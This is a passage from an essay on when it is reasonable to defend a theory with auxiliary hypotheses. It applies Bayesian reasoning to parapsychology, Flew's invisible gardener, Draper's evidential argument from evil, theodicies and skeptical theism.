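We can't use the rule to predict whether a defence will succeed. Newton's theory had even more credit after the discovery of Neptune, but Vulcan, the planet later proposed to defend it, didn't exist. As a strict ban, the rule would also be unfair to new theories, which have had no time to build a record. It would have barred Copernicus from defending his theory by saying that the stars are very far away. But Meehl was offering broad principles about where to direct effort, and supporters of a new theory can always begin by testing the auxiliary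 they want to blame.

### Rational by the believer's own lights

Meehl asks when people should defend a theory. Gershman argues that someone who follows the rules of probability would keep believing a theory through many failures if they began with a strong belief in it and tended to think of auxiliary hypotheses that closely fit whatever went wrong.

Gershman starts from Strevens's formula, under which the core theory loses little probability if it was much more probable than the auxiliary. The formula assumes that E is certain whenever the theory is true and the auxiliary false. To justify that assumption, he argues that people expect few causes to be at work and each cause to produce its effects almost always. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

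In a famous 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Each side became more convinced of its original view. The model could explain this result, which many psychologists took as a sign of irrationality. Someone who suspects researchers of distorting their findings may treat an unwelcome study mainly as evidence of bias.

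Gershman and colleagues also tested the idea with a game in which people looked for gold in two mines. They told players that in one part of the game a tycoon sometimes secretly put gold in the mine, and that in another part a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks. Players learned more from finding rocks when they could not blame the rocks on the tycoon than when they could blame them on the bandit. They therefore took some account of whether an excuse was available, although they were too optimistic overall.

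In such a model, the effect of repeated failures depends on whether one excuse covers them all. Suppose a parapsychologist is 90 per cent confident in psi, and that experiments always fail if there is no psi. If every failure needs a new, unrelated excuse with a probability of 50 per cent, the odds she gives psi halve each time, and after five failures she is only 22 per cent confident. Holocaust deniers similarly need one excuse after another. They may explain the loss of six million European Jews by saying that the victims emigrated, but then they have to claim that the immigration records are false and explain why anyone falsified them. If the parapsychologist can instead blame every failure on the presence of sceptics, her odds halve only once, and she stays 82 per cent confident however many experiments fail.

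Her arithmetic is correct. Whether she is being reasonable depends on what grounds she had, before any of the failures, for being 90 per cent confident in psi and for thinking it so likely that sceptics suppress it. Gershman does not claim to have shown that such beliefs are justified. He leaves open whether people reason this way, and notes that wishful thinking could explain much of the same behaviour.

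The model also makes the first failure look less damaging to the theory than it should. Gershman argues that once E has happened, someone who expects few causes will assign nearly all their probability to excuses that fit E. But the effect of E on the theory depends on how probable those excuses were beforehand. Suppose a believer can think of ten equally probable excuses, each of which would lead to a different result. Even if she is sure that one of them is true, the actual result had a probability of only one in ten. If a rival theory predicted that result, as the absence of psi predicts a failed experiment, she should lose much of her confidence in her own theory. She has less reason to be surprised when the same thing happens again, so the model explains why people ignore the tenth failure better than it explains why they ignored the first.

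Meehl's rule helps distinguish believers whom Gershman's model treats alike. A follower of Newton in 1846 and a parapsychologist today might both be 90 per cent confident in their theories, but the Newtonian could point to a long series of precise predictions that anyone could check. Parapsychologists point to their positive experiments, which sceptics attribute to poor methods and unpublished failures. Further argument about the old experiments is unlikely to settle this, but the two sides can agree on a new experiment before they know the result.

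Researchers did this with an experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem. He had reported in 2011 that people could guess slightly better than chance which of two curtains on a screen would hide a picture, before a computer chose the curtain. *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023) describes a replication in several laboratories, with safeguards that let outsiders check each step. Believers and sceptics had agreed on the design beforehand. Participants in the replication guessed correctly 49.89 per cent of the time, compared with 53.07 per cent in Bem's experiment.

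## Are explanations of why God permits evil ad hoc?

In 1950 the English philosopher Antony Flew, in *Theology & Falsification*, accused religious believers of protecting their belief with one excuse after another. In his story, two explorers find a jungle clearing where flowers and weeds are growing. One says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so he suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. He then says nobody can touch, smell or hear the gardener either. The other explorer asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

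Flew thought the belief that God loves us as a father loves his children could go the same way. In his example, a child is dying of throat cancer. The child's father is frantic, but God does nothing obvious to help. The believer explains that God's love is not merely human love, or that we can't understand it. Flew asks what would have to happen before the believer admitted that God does not love us. If nothing would, he argues, the believer is no longer asserting anything, and the belief has died "the death by a thousand qualifications".

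The undetectable gardener differs from no gardener, because he pulls up weeds. The explorer's belief therefore seems to have become improbable rather than empty. Suppose the explorer was 50 per cent confident of a gardener at first, and thought there was a 1 in 20 chance that no fence or dog could detect any such gardener. After the search, his confidence should be (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5), or about 5 per cent.

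Some philosophers limit what God's goodness requires of him. Mark Murphy, whom Church, McAllister and Spiegel (2025) mention in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of evil*, holds that God has reasons to promote our well-being but that these reasons don't require him to do so. If he is right, suffering is less surprising. But the good things in life are then weaker evidence for God, because his goodness gives us less reason to expect them.

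### Contradiction or evidence?

In this debate, "evil" covers everything bad, including pain and disease as well as wrongdoing. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in 1955 that evil contradicts theism, the claim that an all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect person created the universe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evidential Problem of Evil* explains that deriving a contradiction requires further premises, such as that a perfectly good being would want to prevent all evil.

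The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga replied in 1974 with his free-will defence. Suppose a choice is free only if nothing else determines it. Then even God can't give people free choices and also guarantee that they always choose well. He might still create free people, because a world with them is more valuable than one without. Most philosophers came to accept that evil does not contradict theism, and critics of theism turned to the weaker claim that evil is evidence against it.

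A defence in Plantinga's sense only has to describe a possible situation in which God and evil both exist. However unlikely that situation is, its possibility shows that the two do not contradict each other. A theodicy proposes an explanation of why God permits evil, and it has to be plausible as well as possible. Someone can accept that God might have a reason to permit suffering and still think it very improbable that he has one.

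Earthquakes and diseases show why this difference matters. Human choices do not cause most of them, and animals suffered long before there were any humans. Plantinga suggested that fallen angels, who are also free beings, might be responsible. If this is possible, natural evils don't contradict theism.

The suggestion that fallen angels cause natural evils does much worse as a theodicy. In *The Existence of God*, Richard Swinburne (2004) accepts that fallen angels could account for natural evils of every kind. But he finds little independent evidence for them, and theism doesn't make them especially probable, since God could create humans if he wanted creatures with serious free choices. Traditionally, one free choice fixes an angel's character permanently, so Swinburne thinks we would also have to assume that the angels knew, when they made that choice, that God had promised them some power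 over the world. Swinburne, himself a Christian, objects to this explanation because adding a hypothesis to a theory makes the theory less probable.

### Draper's hypothesis of indifference

The philosopher Paul Draper published one of the most influential arguments of this kind in "Pain and Pleasure: An Evidential Problem for Theists" (1989). He compares theism with a rival, the hypothesis of indifference, which holds that neither the nature nor the condition of sentient creatures on earth results from kind or cruel actions by nonhuman persons. The hypothesis allows for a creator, but only one who doesn't care what happens to us.

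Draper's evidence is the whole pattern of pain and pleasure, including who feels them and when. Most parts of living things, such as hearts and teeth, help them survive or reproduce. Pain and pleasure often do too. The pain of a burn makes us pull our hand out of the fire, and the pleasure of eating keeps us fed. If indifference is true, we have no reason to expect pain and pleasure to work differently from hearts and teeth.

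If theism is true, we should be less confident that pain would simply serve survival and reproduction, because pain, unlike a heart, is bad in itself. A morally perfect God would need a moral reason to permit even useful pain, and an all-powerful God could presumably make animals avoid fire without it.

Draper divides the facts about pain and pleasure into three groups. The first is biologically useful pain and pleasure in beings who can act rightly or wrongly, and the second is the same in other creatures, such as animals. The third is pain and pleasure with no known biological use, such as the agony of someone trapped in a fire. This agony is unsurprising on indifference, because a system that makes us flee from fire will also cause pain when we can't flee. If God permitted biologically useless pain, we would expect it to serve some moral purpose, such as justice or the growth of virtue,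 but who suffers it seems to have little to do with either.

The three probability ratios multiply, so if each group of facts were five times as probable on indifference as on theism, taking the earlier groups as given, all three together would be 125 times as probable. Draper gives no such figures, but he concludes that the facts are much more probable on indifference, and that this is a good reason to reject theism unless other evidence outweighs it.

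### What a theodicy has to do

The facts about pain and pleasure (E) are surprising on theism (T) given the auxiliary assumption that God would have no good reason to permit such a pattern. A theodicy replaces that assumption with a claim (A*) about what God's reason is. Draper applies the averaging rule, under which P(E|T) depends on both how probable A* is on theism and how well A* explains the facts.

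Suppose that P(A*|T), the probability of A* if theism is true, is 0.1. Suppose also that A* would make the facts 0.5 probable, and that without it they would be only 0.01 probable. Then

P(E|T) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059

If the facts have a probability of 0.5 on indifference, they still favour indifference by more than 8 to 1. The theodicy explains them as well as indifference does, but theism gave little reason to expect the theodicy to be true. If A* had a probability of 0.8 on theism, P(E|T) would be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.4, and the facts would favour indifference only slightly.

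A theodicy can therefore fail in two ways. The added claim may be improbable given theism, like the claim about fallen angels, or it may be probable but still not lead us to expect the facts.

In *Are Theodicies ad hoc?*, Peoples deals mainly with the first kind of failure. He is replying to the British philosopher Stephen Law, who had called theodicies ad hoc in Popper's sense because they lead to no new tests. Peoples recalls a school friend who boasted that his family's car had monster truck wheels. When Peoples said he had seen the car with ordinary wheels, the friend replied that his parents changed them whenever they saw Peoples coming. Owning such wheels gives us no reason to expect this. By contrast, Peoples argues, a loving God would probably want people to love him freely, to develop virtues such as compassion, and to live in a world with regular natural laws.

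This is a good reason to give some theodicies a fairly high P(A*|T), but it does not show that they make the actual pattern of suffering probable. Peoples asks believers only for some circumstances in which God might permit the suffering that exists, which is all a defence needs. That achieves little because, as Law also argues, someone who believed in a perfectly evil God could explain the good in the world with similar stories, for instance that people must have something to love before they can suffer its loss.

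### Two theodicies based on free will

Draper's discussion of free will focuses on the second kind of failure. He considers two theodicies, assumes for the sake of argument that God has the aims they attribute to him, and asks what else we should then expect.

In the first, God wants people to do more right than wrong of their own free will. This would explain why he allows some wrongdoing, but not why pain and pleasure follow the pattern they do. A theist might add that God uses pain and pleasure to encourage people to act well without forcing them. We should then expect pain and pleasure to encourage good behaviour fairly reliably. Sometimes they do, as when guilt hurts. But cruelty and theft can be very enjoyable, and pain can make people selfish. Swinburne himself remarks that starvation and disease have often led one group to oppress another. So the added claim predicts a more reliable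 connection between pleasure and right action than we find.

In the second theodicy, God wants people to make very important moral decisions, so they must be able to do one another serious harm. This better explains why God does not stop a murderer. Draper replies by comparing God with a good parent, who gives a child more responsibility as the child learns to handle it and takes some back if the child abuses it. We would expect God to do the same, but people often have great power over others when they are plainly unfit for it, as when a dictator who has killed thousands is still able to kill thousands more.

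A theist can answer that responsibility means little if God withdraws it whenever people misuse it. This is a fair point if God would have to step in every time, but a weaker one if God could limit just the worst abuses, as parents do. The theist could add that God has some reason for never limiting even the worst abuses, but that would be another claim with its own probability on theism.

Draper's method also answers part of Law's complaint. Each of these theodicies has consequences beyond the suffering it was introduced to explain, so we can check it, but those consequences fit poorly with what we already know.

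### What Swinburne adds to theism

Swinburne thinks we can explain the kinds of evil in the world without adding anything to theism. Nobody can bear pain bravely without being in pain, or help a sufferer if no one suffers. God could let us believe falsely that other people were suffering, but Swinburne thinks this deception would be wrong. He applies the argument to animals too. A deer can't lead a lion away from her young unless lions are a real danger, and they would not be if they never caught a deer.

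In Swinburne's view, four conditions must hold for God to permit an evil. There must be no other possible and morally acceptable way to get the good that the evil serves, and God must actually bring about that good. God must also have the right to make this particular individual suffer, and it must be probable that the good outweighs the evil.

Swinburne finds the amount of suffering harder to explain than its kinds, and he feels "considerable initial sympathy" with the objection that God, if he exists, has overdone it. He replies that every reduction in suffering would also remove some good. If the Hiroshima bomb had burned one person fewer, there would have been a little less opportunity for courage and sympathy, and fewer relatives with a strong desire to campaign against nuclear weapons. He argues that a world without terrible harms would be a "toy-world", in which our choices did not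 matter very much.

This reply proves too much, because it would apply equally well if there were ten times as much suffering. A theory that can accommodate almost any amount gives no particular amount a high probability, just as a theory with a free parameter gains little support from a measurement used to set that parameter. Swinburne does recognize some limits on suffering. He notes that lives are short and that pain can get only so intense, and he holds that God has no right to give anyone a life that is bad on balance unless God makes up for it after death.

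That last condition requires Swinburne to add to theism after all. If some people's lives on earth are bad on balance, God must give them a good life after death. He is also inclined to think that a God who asked so much of us would become human and share our suffering, as a good king shares the hardships he demands of his people in a war. Swinburne accepts that each addition makes theism more complicated, and that the amount of evil is therefore evidence against God.

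He thinks adding these hypotheses weakens theism only slightly, because a good God might well do both things anyway. Giving people life after death is good even when they need no compensation. In terms of the averaging rule, he is claiming that P(A*|T) is fairly high. He could not claim this about fallen angels, so he can consistently reject them and accept an afterlife.

Swinburne's argument is sound as far as it goes, but its strength depends on a judgment about what a perfect being would do, and we have no other cases to check such judgments against. He also has to use the same description of what God would do throughout the argument. It may be quite probable that God would provide some kind of afterlife, but much less probable that he would first permit a short life of agony and then compensate for it. If the theodicy needs the more specific claim, Swinburne can't assign it the probability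 of the vaguer one.

### Do some religions already expect suffering?

Few believers accept only the claim that a perfect person created the universe. Christians already believe that God became human and that there is life after death. Swinburne concludes that evil is evidence against theism in general but not good evidence against Christianity. An example shows how both can be true even though Christianity implies theism.

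Suppose theism starts at 50 per cent. If it is true, there is a 70 per cent chance that God provides an afterlife and shares our suffering. Call these the two additions. Suppose also that the actual amount of suffering is 0.5 probable if there is no God, 0.5 probable on theism with the additions, and impossible on theism without them. Then we get:

| | Before considering suffering | After |
|---|---|---|
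| Theism with the additions | 35% | 41% |
| Theism without the additions | 15% | 0% |
| No God | 50% | 59% |

Theism as a whole falls from 50 to 41 per cent, while theism with the additions rises from 35 to 41. But theism with the additions is never more probable than theism. If the additions had only a 10 per cent chance on theism, theism as a whole would fall to about 9 per cent, and theism with the additions would rise from 5 to about 9. A religion that already includes the additions starts with a lower probability because of them, unless there is separate evidence for them. Swinburne agrees, and argues elsewhere that there is such evidence for Christianity. The same reasoning applies to a religion that already includes fallen angels.

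The philosopher Richard Otte has objected that Draper's argument is irrelevant to ordinary believers because it concerns such a general form of theism. Many religions do lead their followers to expect suffering, but expecting suffering in general doesn't mean expecting the specific facts in Draper's argument. For example, a warning that the faithful will face persecution gives us no reason to expect animals to feel pain mainly when something threatens their survival or reproduction.

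Recent theodicies draw more on particular religions. According to Church and colleagues, many philosophers now hold that terrible suffering must benefit the sufferer, that the benefit must grow out of the suffering itself, and that the sufferer must eventually stop wishing it had never happened. This doesn't always happen before death, so these theodicies rely on an afterlife, usually a Christian one. These requirements make it easier to see God as loving, but they mean more has to be true for the theodicy to succeed.

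### Does the comparison threaten belief?

Plantinga denies that the facts are more probable on indifference than on theism. But in *Draper's Argument*, a section of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), he mainly argues that it would hardly matter if they were. He gives the example of his belief that George, an academic, is not a Catholic. George teaches at Notre Dame, a Catholic university, and this is much more probable if he is a Catholic. It doesn't make Plantinga doubt his belief, because he also knows that George is an elder in a Protestant church. Plantinga thinks most of our beliefs have some rival that makes something we know more probable, so it is not very significant that theism does too.

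Suppose that Catholic academics are 25 times as likely as others to teach at Notre Dame, and that George's position in his church is 1,000 times as likely if he is not a Catholic as if he is. Together, the two facts favour his not being a Catholic by 40 to 1. Plantinga is right that a belief can survive contrary evidence of this kind. But George's teaching at Notre Dame is still evidence that he is a Catholic, and without the evidence about his church it would be a good reason to think so. Draper likewise claims only that pain and pleasure give us a reason to reject theism if nothing outweighs that reason.

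Plantinga's deeper objection is that most believers don't accept God as an explanation of anything. If Christianity is true, he argues, their belief probably comes from a source of knowledge that God gave them, which he calls the internal instigation of the Holy Spirit. In that case, they can learn of Draper's facts and still believe as firmly as before. He accepts that someone who believed in God only as the best explanation of certain facts would be in trouble if another hypothesis explained them better.

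However, a belief can lose support even if it isn't an explanation. In one of Plantinga's own examples, you vaguely remember that a friend is on holiday at Cape Cod, but his postcards come from Grand Teton National Park. You should start to doubt your memory. Similarly, a believer with strong independent grounds may rationally keep believing in God. But if the facts about evil are less probable on theism than on its denial, she should become at least slightly less confident, unless she had already allowed for them. McGrew describes keeping the same confidence in that case as failing to count the cost.

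### Can we make the comparison at all?

Perrine (2024), in *Methodological Worries for Humean Arguments from Evil*, raises a more technical problem. We already know the facts about pain and pleasure, and if we include them in our background knowledge, they have a probability of 1 on both theism and indifference, so they can't favor either one. Draper therefore asks how probable they would be independently of our observations of them. Perrine can imagine not knowing that he broke his ankle as a child, but he doesn't think anyone can set aside everything they know about good and evil, which includes much of history, politics and medicine. He compares it to tearing half the pages out of a trilogy of novels and using the rest to estimate how the subplots probably go.

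He adds that even if we could do this, Draper's argument would fail. Draper needs background knowledge that leads us to expect pain to be biologically useful, so that adding theism weakens this expectation and adding indifference doesn't change it. But if we set aside what we know about pain, we seem to lose our reason for expecting it to be useful.

The second problem is less serious if we consider only pain and pleasure, as Draper did in 1989, rather than everything good and evil. We can know that hearts, teeth and immune systems help animals survive without knowing anything about pain. That gives us some reason to expect that pain, if animals feel it, will help them survive too. Perrine's first problem remains, since it is very hard to estimate how surprising a familiar fact would have been before we knew it. We may be able to tell that useless agony is more surprising if theism is true,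 but nobody can say with confidence whether it is twice or a thousand times as surprising.

Church and colleagues describe a study of how people make this judgment. Participants imagined two planets with creatures like ours. An all-powerful and wholly good God had created one, and supernatural beings had no influence on the condition of the humans on the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each planet would have a distribution of pain and pleasure similar to ours. The average was 4.41 for God's planet and 4.83 for the other. About 41 per cent gave the planet without supernatural influence a higher rating, and 28 per cent rated it at least two points higher.

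These results give Draper only modest support. Atheists and agnostics, who were overrepresented in the sample, were more likely to agree with him. Believers may also have rated God's planet highly just because they think God made ours. A difference of less than half a point hardly suggests that most people find the facts much more probable on indifference.

Perrine also points out that theists count consciousness and free will as evidence for God, and that facts about pain already imply that consciousness exists. It may therefore seem impossible to weigh pain separately from the evidence for theism. But we can count consciousness first, and then ask how probable the pattern of pain is, given that there are conscious creatures:

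P(consciousness and pattern|T) = P(consciousness|T) × P(pattern|T and consciousness)

The same formula works for indifference, so we need not count any evidence twice.

### Is indifference tailored to the facts?

A theist could accuse Draper of choosing the hypothesis of indifference because it fits the world we see. Draper tries to rule this out by requiring a serious rival to be at least as plausible as theism initially and not to be ad hoc, meaning that nobody has arbitrarily built the facts into it. For example, the hypothesis that an all-powerful being wanted exactly the pains and pleasures that exist is ad hoc, because it makes the facts certain only by including them. The hypothesis of indifference doesn't mention any pattern of pain and pleasure. It also claims much less than theism does, because it is compatible with there being no supernatural beings and with many kinds of supernatural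 being.

A more damaging form of the charge is that indifference predicts very little by itself, and Draper gets his predictions by combining it with what we know about living things. Someone who knew only that no kind or cruel being had shaped life on earth would have little reason to expect animals, let alone animals that feel. Swinburne argues that conscious creatures who understand right and wrong are much more probable if God exists.

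Suppose he is right, and that such creatures are 20 times as probable on theism as on indifference. If the pattern of their pain and pleasure is then 8 times as probable on indifference, the evidence as a whole favours theism by 20 to 8. A defender of indifference could add that the laws of nature happen to produce conscious life, but she would have to include the probability of that claim on indifference in the calculation, just as a theist has to include the probability of a theodicy.

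## Does an appeal to God's unknown reasons avoid the cost?

A theist who doubts every theodicy can still say that God permits suffering for a good reason that we don't know. This seems to avoid adding an improbable claim to theism, because the theist doesn't name a reason. Skeptical theism is the view that our failure to see a good reason for an evil is little or no evidence that God has none. The American philosopher Stephen Wykstra proposed it in 1984, and Draper named it, according to Rhoda (2018). The skepticism is about our knowledge of God's reasons, so an atheist could accept it too.

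### From "we see no reason" to "there is none"

Wykstra was replying to a 1979 argument by William Rowe. Oliveira sets out both sides in *Skeptical Theism*. Rowe describes a fawn that suffers terribly in a forest fire, and we can see no good that would justify God in permitting this. Rowe grants that there might be one, but he thinks it absurd to suppose that there is a justifying good behind every case of apparently pointless suffering, when the cases are so many and varied. He concludes that it is reasonable to believe some suffering has no justification. Since a perfect God would permit no such suffering, it is also reasonable to believe there is no God, unless other evidence outweighs this.

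Wykstra replied that not seeing something is evidence that it isn't there only if we would probably see it if it were. If someone looks through a doorway into a room the size of an aircraft hangar, full of bulldozers and dead elephants, and sees no table, they shouldn't conclude that the room has none.

Suppose a justifying good is as likely to exist as not. If we had a 95 per cent chance of noticing it, our failure to see one would lower its probability from 50 to about 5 per cent. If we had a 1 per cent chance, the probability would fall only to 49.7 per cent. Wykstra thinks we are much nearer the second case. He suggests that God's wisdom exceeds ours about as much as an adult's exceeds a one-month-old baby's, and a baby that young can't be expected to see why its parents allow it to suffer some pain.

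Rowe later argued instead that because no good we know of justifies certain horrors, probably no good does, just as we infer that no iron floats on water because none of the iron we know of does. Michael Bergmann, another skeptical theist, replied that we have reason to think our samples of iron are typical, but no reason to think the goods we know of are typical of all goods.

These replies are fairly convincing against Rowe, but they concern only what follows from our failure to see a reason. In a 2014 passage reproduced in Secular Frontier's *Quote of the Day by Paul Draper*, Draper accepts for the sake of argument that we shouldn't expect to know God's reasons, but points out that it doesn't follow that the evils themselves are weak evidence. In his own argument, he never infers that God has no reason from our failure to see one.

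### Does the claim add anything to theism?

Skeptical theists hold that they are not adding a hypothesis to theism, since an all-knowing being would naturally have reasons beyond our grasp. Perrine defends this in *Skeptical Theism and Morriston’s Humean Argument from Evil* by comparing God to an expert. Someone who knows a little chess can recognize some of a grandmaster's reasons for a move, but shouldn't expect to recognize all of them. If God exists, he is an expert on good and evil, and we know only a little about them. The claim that God may have reasons we can't see is therefore very probable on theism.

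Draper answers that if A* is certain given theism, adding it doesn't lower the theory's probability, but it doesn't make the facts any more probable on theism either, because P(E|T and A*) is the same as P(E|T). He adds that, before we look at the world, we have no more cause to expect God to have unknown reasons for permitting the suffering we see than for preventing it.

Anna could make the same mistake about her rash. She can be almost certain that some causes of rashes are unknown to her, but to avoid blaming the medicine she needs the much stronger claim that one of those unknown causes gave her this rash. Similarly, a theist needs to claim that hidden reasons do justify the evils we observe, not just that God's reasons may be hidden.

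The stronger claim implies that the evils exist, so before we observe them it can't be more probable on theism than the evils themselves. It seems almost certain to a believer only in hindsight, as the planted fossils did to the creationist.

Even with Draper's symmetry, the more we think we don't know about God's reasons, the less surprising an evil is on theism. Suppose the reasons we know of count against permitting some evil by 10 units, and unknown reasons are as likely to shift the balance towards permission as towards prevention. If the shift follows a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 5 units, there is about a 2 per cent chance that God permits the evil. With a standard deviation of 10 the chance is 16 per cent, and with 100 it is 46 per cent, but it never reaches 50 per cent.

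This helps the theist with a single evil, but less with many. If there were a 46 per cent chance that God would permit each of 20 evils, and the reasons for them were unrelated, the chance that God would permit them all would be less than 1 in 5 million. That chance would be much higher if one unknown reason covered most of them, but the claim that one does is more specific and has its own probability on theism.

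### Which version of theism should we test?

Most theories come in several versions, and what a theory leads us to expect depends on which version is most probable. Perrine and Wykstra, in *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, argue that we can't say how well theism fits the facts about suffering until we have worked out its best version. They accept that people can abuse the freedom to choose a version. In their example, a student sees Wykstra at a midweek Mass and guesses that he is Catholic. The student then learns that Wykstra teaches at Calvin, a Protestant college, and takes communion at a Protestant church every Sunday. To save the guess, the student supposes that the Vatican has sent Wykstra on a secret mission to divide the Protestants. This version fits all the student's evidence, but it was far less probable to begin with than the simple claim that Wykstra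 is Catholic.

They contrast this with a simplified story about physics around 1880. One physicist thinks matter is continuous, and another thinks it consists of tiny grains. Each time someone builds a finer cutting instrument, it still cuts matter wherever they choose. This seems to favour continuous matter, because grains might have shown up at any stage. But Lord Rayleigh calculated that a film of olive oil on water was only about a billionth of a metre thick. If matter has grains, they must therefore be too small to detect with any such instrument, so the failure to find them is no longer evidence against them.

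The physicist who believes in grains avoids the student's mistake because the evidence about their size comes from oil films, not from the failed attempts to find them. Perrine and Wykstra accept that a theist who wants to answer Draper this way must find an addition that is very probable on theism and that makes the facts about suffering roughly as probable as they are on the rival hypothesis. A theodicy must meet the same conditions under the averaging rule.

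They propose a "moderate" skeptical theism, on which we can be confident that we know some of the goods God values, but should have middling to low confidence that we can see how those goods connect with particular evils. We should be very unsure that we know all the goods or how much each one matters.

To show how someone might come to accept it, they adapt a story of Draper's in which two long-lived aliens, Theo and Natty, watch life evolve on earth. Natty, who doesn't believe in God, expects the first animals that can feel to flourish or die young about as often as plants do. Theo begins as a "naive" theist who thinks she can see all of God's reasons, and she wrongly expects the animals to do better. She decides that she was naive, and that God probably values regular laws and continuity in nature more than she had realized. From then on, her predictions are much like Natty's.

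This is a reasonable way for Theo to learn, but it doesn't repair the damage that her failed prediction did to theism. Suppose theism and naturalism (Natty's view) start at 50 per cent each, and that Theo gives nine-tenths of her probability for theism to the naive version and a tenth to the skeptical one. At each stage of evolution, the facts have a probability of 0.1 on naive theism and 0.8 on both skeptical theism and naturalism. Then we get:

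| | Probability of theism | Share of it on the skeptical version |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 10% |
| After one stage | 18% | 47% |
| After two stages | 10% | 88% |
| After three stages | 9% | 98% |

Theism's probability stops falling once the skeptical version accounts for most of it, but the earlier loss remains. If skeptical theism had held nine-tenths of theism's probability from the start, theism would have fallen only to about 47 per cent. So moving to a more specific version is legitimate if the reasons for it would have been good before the prediction failed, or if we adopt it because of the failure and count the loss. The move becomes a retreat when someone makes it after a failure and treats theism as if it had been the new version all along.

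Perrine's comparison with an expert is the right kind of reason, because nobody needs to know about suffering to see that God would know more than we do. But it supports only the claim that we should expect to miss some of God's reasons. Theo also needs the claim that God values regular laws enough to let animals fare as badly as plants, and the comparison doesn't support that.

Perrine and Wykstra also object that Draper has offered only a few generalizations about pain and pleasure, when the facts would fill an encyclopedia. They think he must show that no good version of theism fits those facts. Their objection is fair if Draper claims to have shown that theism is improbable. But theists who say that suffering is not evidence against God are also making a claim, and they have no more data than he does.

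### If we can't tell what theism predicts

Some skeptical theists go further and claim that we have no idea how probable the world's suffering is if God exists. Bergmann says that we are "in the dark" about it. Peter van Inwagen points out that, for all we know, every possible world with creatures like us either contains about as much suffering as ours or has wildly irregular laws of nature. We can imagine a pleasant world without disease, but not in enough detail to tell whether it is possible. On this view, Draper can't say that suffering is less probable on theism than on indifference, because nobody can make the comparison.

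Nevin Climenhaga replied in 2025 that this defence would make belief in God unreasonable. In *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, he supposes that theism has a probability of 90 per cent before we consider evil, and that the evils we observe have a probability of 10 per cent if there is no God. If those evils have a probability of 1 in 1,000 on theism, the probability of theism falls to about 8 per cent. It rises to about 99 per cent if they are certain on theism, and falls to zero if they are impossible. Someone with no idea which of these is right therefore cannot tell whether God probably exists.

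Other evidence for God doesn't help. Religious experience may multiply the odds of theism by a thousand, but if those odds could be zero or arbitrarily close to it beforehand, they could still be afterward. Climenhaga imagines someone who prays for a sign and sees the stars rearrange themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed. This person should surely conclude that God probably exists, but couldn't do so if they had no idea at all how probable evil is on theism.

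We can sometimes know a probability without calculating it from others. For example, we know that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads without working out how it might land on later tosses. But Climenhaga compares God with the urn in a standard puzzle, where we have to infer from a ball's colour which of two urns it came from. To do this, we need some idea of how often each urn would give a ball of that colour. Similarly, God would be part of the explanation of what the world is like, so to judge whether he exists, we need some idea of what he would do.

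Climenhaga's argument doesn't require us to know the probability of every trivial fact on theism. Nobody knows exactly how probable it was that you would tie your left shoe first this morning, but it was surely just as probable with God as without him, so it doesn't affect how probable theism is. Skeptical theists who have no idea how probable evil is on theism can't make that comparison for evil. Murphy says that evil has no probability on theism, but this doesn't help, because Climenhaga replies that theism would then have no probability on our total evidence either.

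If a believer can defend belief as reasonable as long as God's existence might be probable, for all we know, then an atheist could defend disbelief in the same way and ignore any further evidence for God. Climenhaga adds that we could also justify believing that a meteorite will wipe out most of humanity tomorrow, since we would know just as little about whether God would permit that.

In *The Limits of Skeptical Theism* (*Ergo*, 2025), Simek asks whether skeptical theists could limit the damage. They might admit that we have some idea how probable all the evil in the world is if theism is true, but deny that we have any idea how probable a single evil is, such as the fawn's suffering. Simek argues that this position is unstable, because our estimate for all the evil together depends on our estimates for individual evils.

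A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion. A collection of evils can't be more probable than any one of its members. If we knew that all the evils together had a probability of at least 1 per cent on theism, we would know that each of them did too. So if we can't set a minimum probability for a single evil, we can't set one for the whole collection. In Climenhaga's argument, the lack of a minimum leads to agnosticism.

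Simek thinks a skeptical theist could avoid the problem by offering a theodicy that explains the whole collection of evils, but doubts that someone so skeptical about God's reasons could make one plausible. The theist could instead admit that we can often estimate how probable an evil is on theism without knowing all its consequences, but then some arguments from a single evil could succeed.

Some skeptical theists avoid these objections. Perry Hendricks denies that the view implies total ignorance of what God would do, and Perrine claims only that we can't estimate the probabilities precisely enough for arguments like Draper's. In Perrine's example, a visitor named Patricia gets lost in a factory that makes red and white widgets in separate rooms. She sees what look like red widgets and thinks she is in a red-widget room. Someone then tells her over an intercom that red light floods a certain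 percentage of the white-widget rooms, but static drowns out the number. She can no longer say that her experience is much more probable in a red-widget room. Replying that the percentage might be tiny doesn't help, because she doesn't know whether it is.

Perrine uses this to answer Draper's point that unknown reasons for and against permitting evil cancel out. His counterpart to the red light is the possibility that hidden goods justify all the evils we observe. He argues that we can't say this possibility is improbable on theism, so we can't say the evils are improbable on theism either. But the possibility implies that the evils exist, so anyone who already has reason to think the evils improbable on theism has the same reason to think the possibility improbable. Patricia's case differs because the intercom gave her new information about the factory.

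Even if Perrine is right, he needs a minimum for how probable the evils are on theism to avoid Climenhaga's conclusion. With Climenhaga's numbers, theism's probability stays above 50 per cent only if the evils are at least a ninth as probable on theism as on atheism. A theist who is sure the evils are that probable is no longer appealing only to ignorance.

### Evidence, but how much?

In 2016 Matthew Benton, John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs argued that evil is evidence against God even if he may have reasons for allowing it that we can't imagine. A world with pleasure but no pain, and good but no evil, would seem to be evidence for God. If finding no evil would have raised the probability of theism, finding evil has to lower it.

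The mere existence of some evil may be weak evidence against God. Suppose theism starts at 50 per cent, and the chance of a world without evil is 20 per cent if God exists and 1 per cent if he doesn't. Finding no evil would raise theism to about 95 per cent, but finding some lowers it only to about 45. The amount and kinds of evil might count for much more. Laura Callahan has replied that dividing up our evidence in the wrong way can mislead us about how learning of evil should affect our beliefs. But anyone who says that evil is no evidence at all against God must also say that a world without evil would have been no evidence for him, which is hard to believe.

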